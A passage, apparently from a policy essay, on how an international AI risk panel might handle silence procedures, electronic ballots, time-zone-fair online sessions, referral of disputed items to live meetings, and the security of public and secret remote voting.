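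The silence procedure needs more care. The panel can send the AI Office a formal alert about a systemic risk, which can have serious consequences for a company. An alert needs support from at least 31 of the 60 members, a simple majority, and a request for information from a company needs 20, a third. If silence counted as support, the panel could issue an alert that most members had never read. The panel should therefore require actual votes for alerts and information requests, and use silence for things like approving minutes.

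### Safeguards for remote decisions

An electronic ballot can require a quorum or a minimum number of votes in favour as a safeguard. Neither makes sense in a silence procedure, because nobody has to answer. The organisers could instead require governments to confirm receipt of the text, and treat the procedure as valid only once enough of them have. A government that confirms receipt and then says nothing has at least had a real chance to object.

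Small governments may also need more than a month to reply, for example if an official has to consult three ministries and the text arrives just before a holiday. A two-month ballot would still save four months on average compared with a yearly meeting, so a panel could allow the extra month for anything that isn't urgent. Reminders take almost no effort, and they work better if each government names a second person to receive them. In a silence procedure, reminders should go to every government that hasn't confirmed receipt, because those governments are the most likely to consent by accident.

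A panel that meets live online can rotate its starting times so that delegates in different time zones share the night work. For example, if four-hour sessions started in turn at 06:00, 14:00 and 22:00 Universal Time, delegates in New York, Paris, Delhi and Fiji would each work at night in one session out of three in summer. This is much fairer than the IPCC's 2022 schedule, but interpreters and support staff would also have to rotate, which costs money. The panel should also publish in advance which subject it will discuss in each session, so that a country with only one delegate can choose which night session to attend.

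The most useful safeguard is a right to move a disputed item from an electronic ballot to a live meeting. Governments could use this right when they want a line reworded, not rejected. But if a single government could invoke it, any opponent could use it to cause delay. A panel could require requests from, say, five governments in at least two regions, and hold an online meeting on that item within 30 days while the other items go ahead by ballot. Bressler and Alstott's rules have no such step.

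The security of a ballot depends on whether votes are public. If they are, the organisers can publish how each government voted and allow a week for corrections. A government whose account had been hacked would then notice the false vote. The organisers also need an official list of who may cast each country's vote, in case two ministries, or two rival governments, both claim the right.

A secret ballot is much harder to run remotely, because nobody can check the result against a published list of how each member voted. A delegate voting from an office may also have a superior watching the screen, which a voting booth prevents. In June 2020, when the General Assembly was making ordinary decisions by silence procedure, it still elected new members of the Security Council in person. Delegates came to the hall in groups at set times to cast paper ballots, and 192 of the 193 members voted. IPCC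 governments elect their bureau by secret ballot, and a panel that also uses secret ballots should probably hold those elections at its in-person meeting, even if it votes on everything else remotely.
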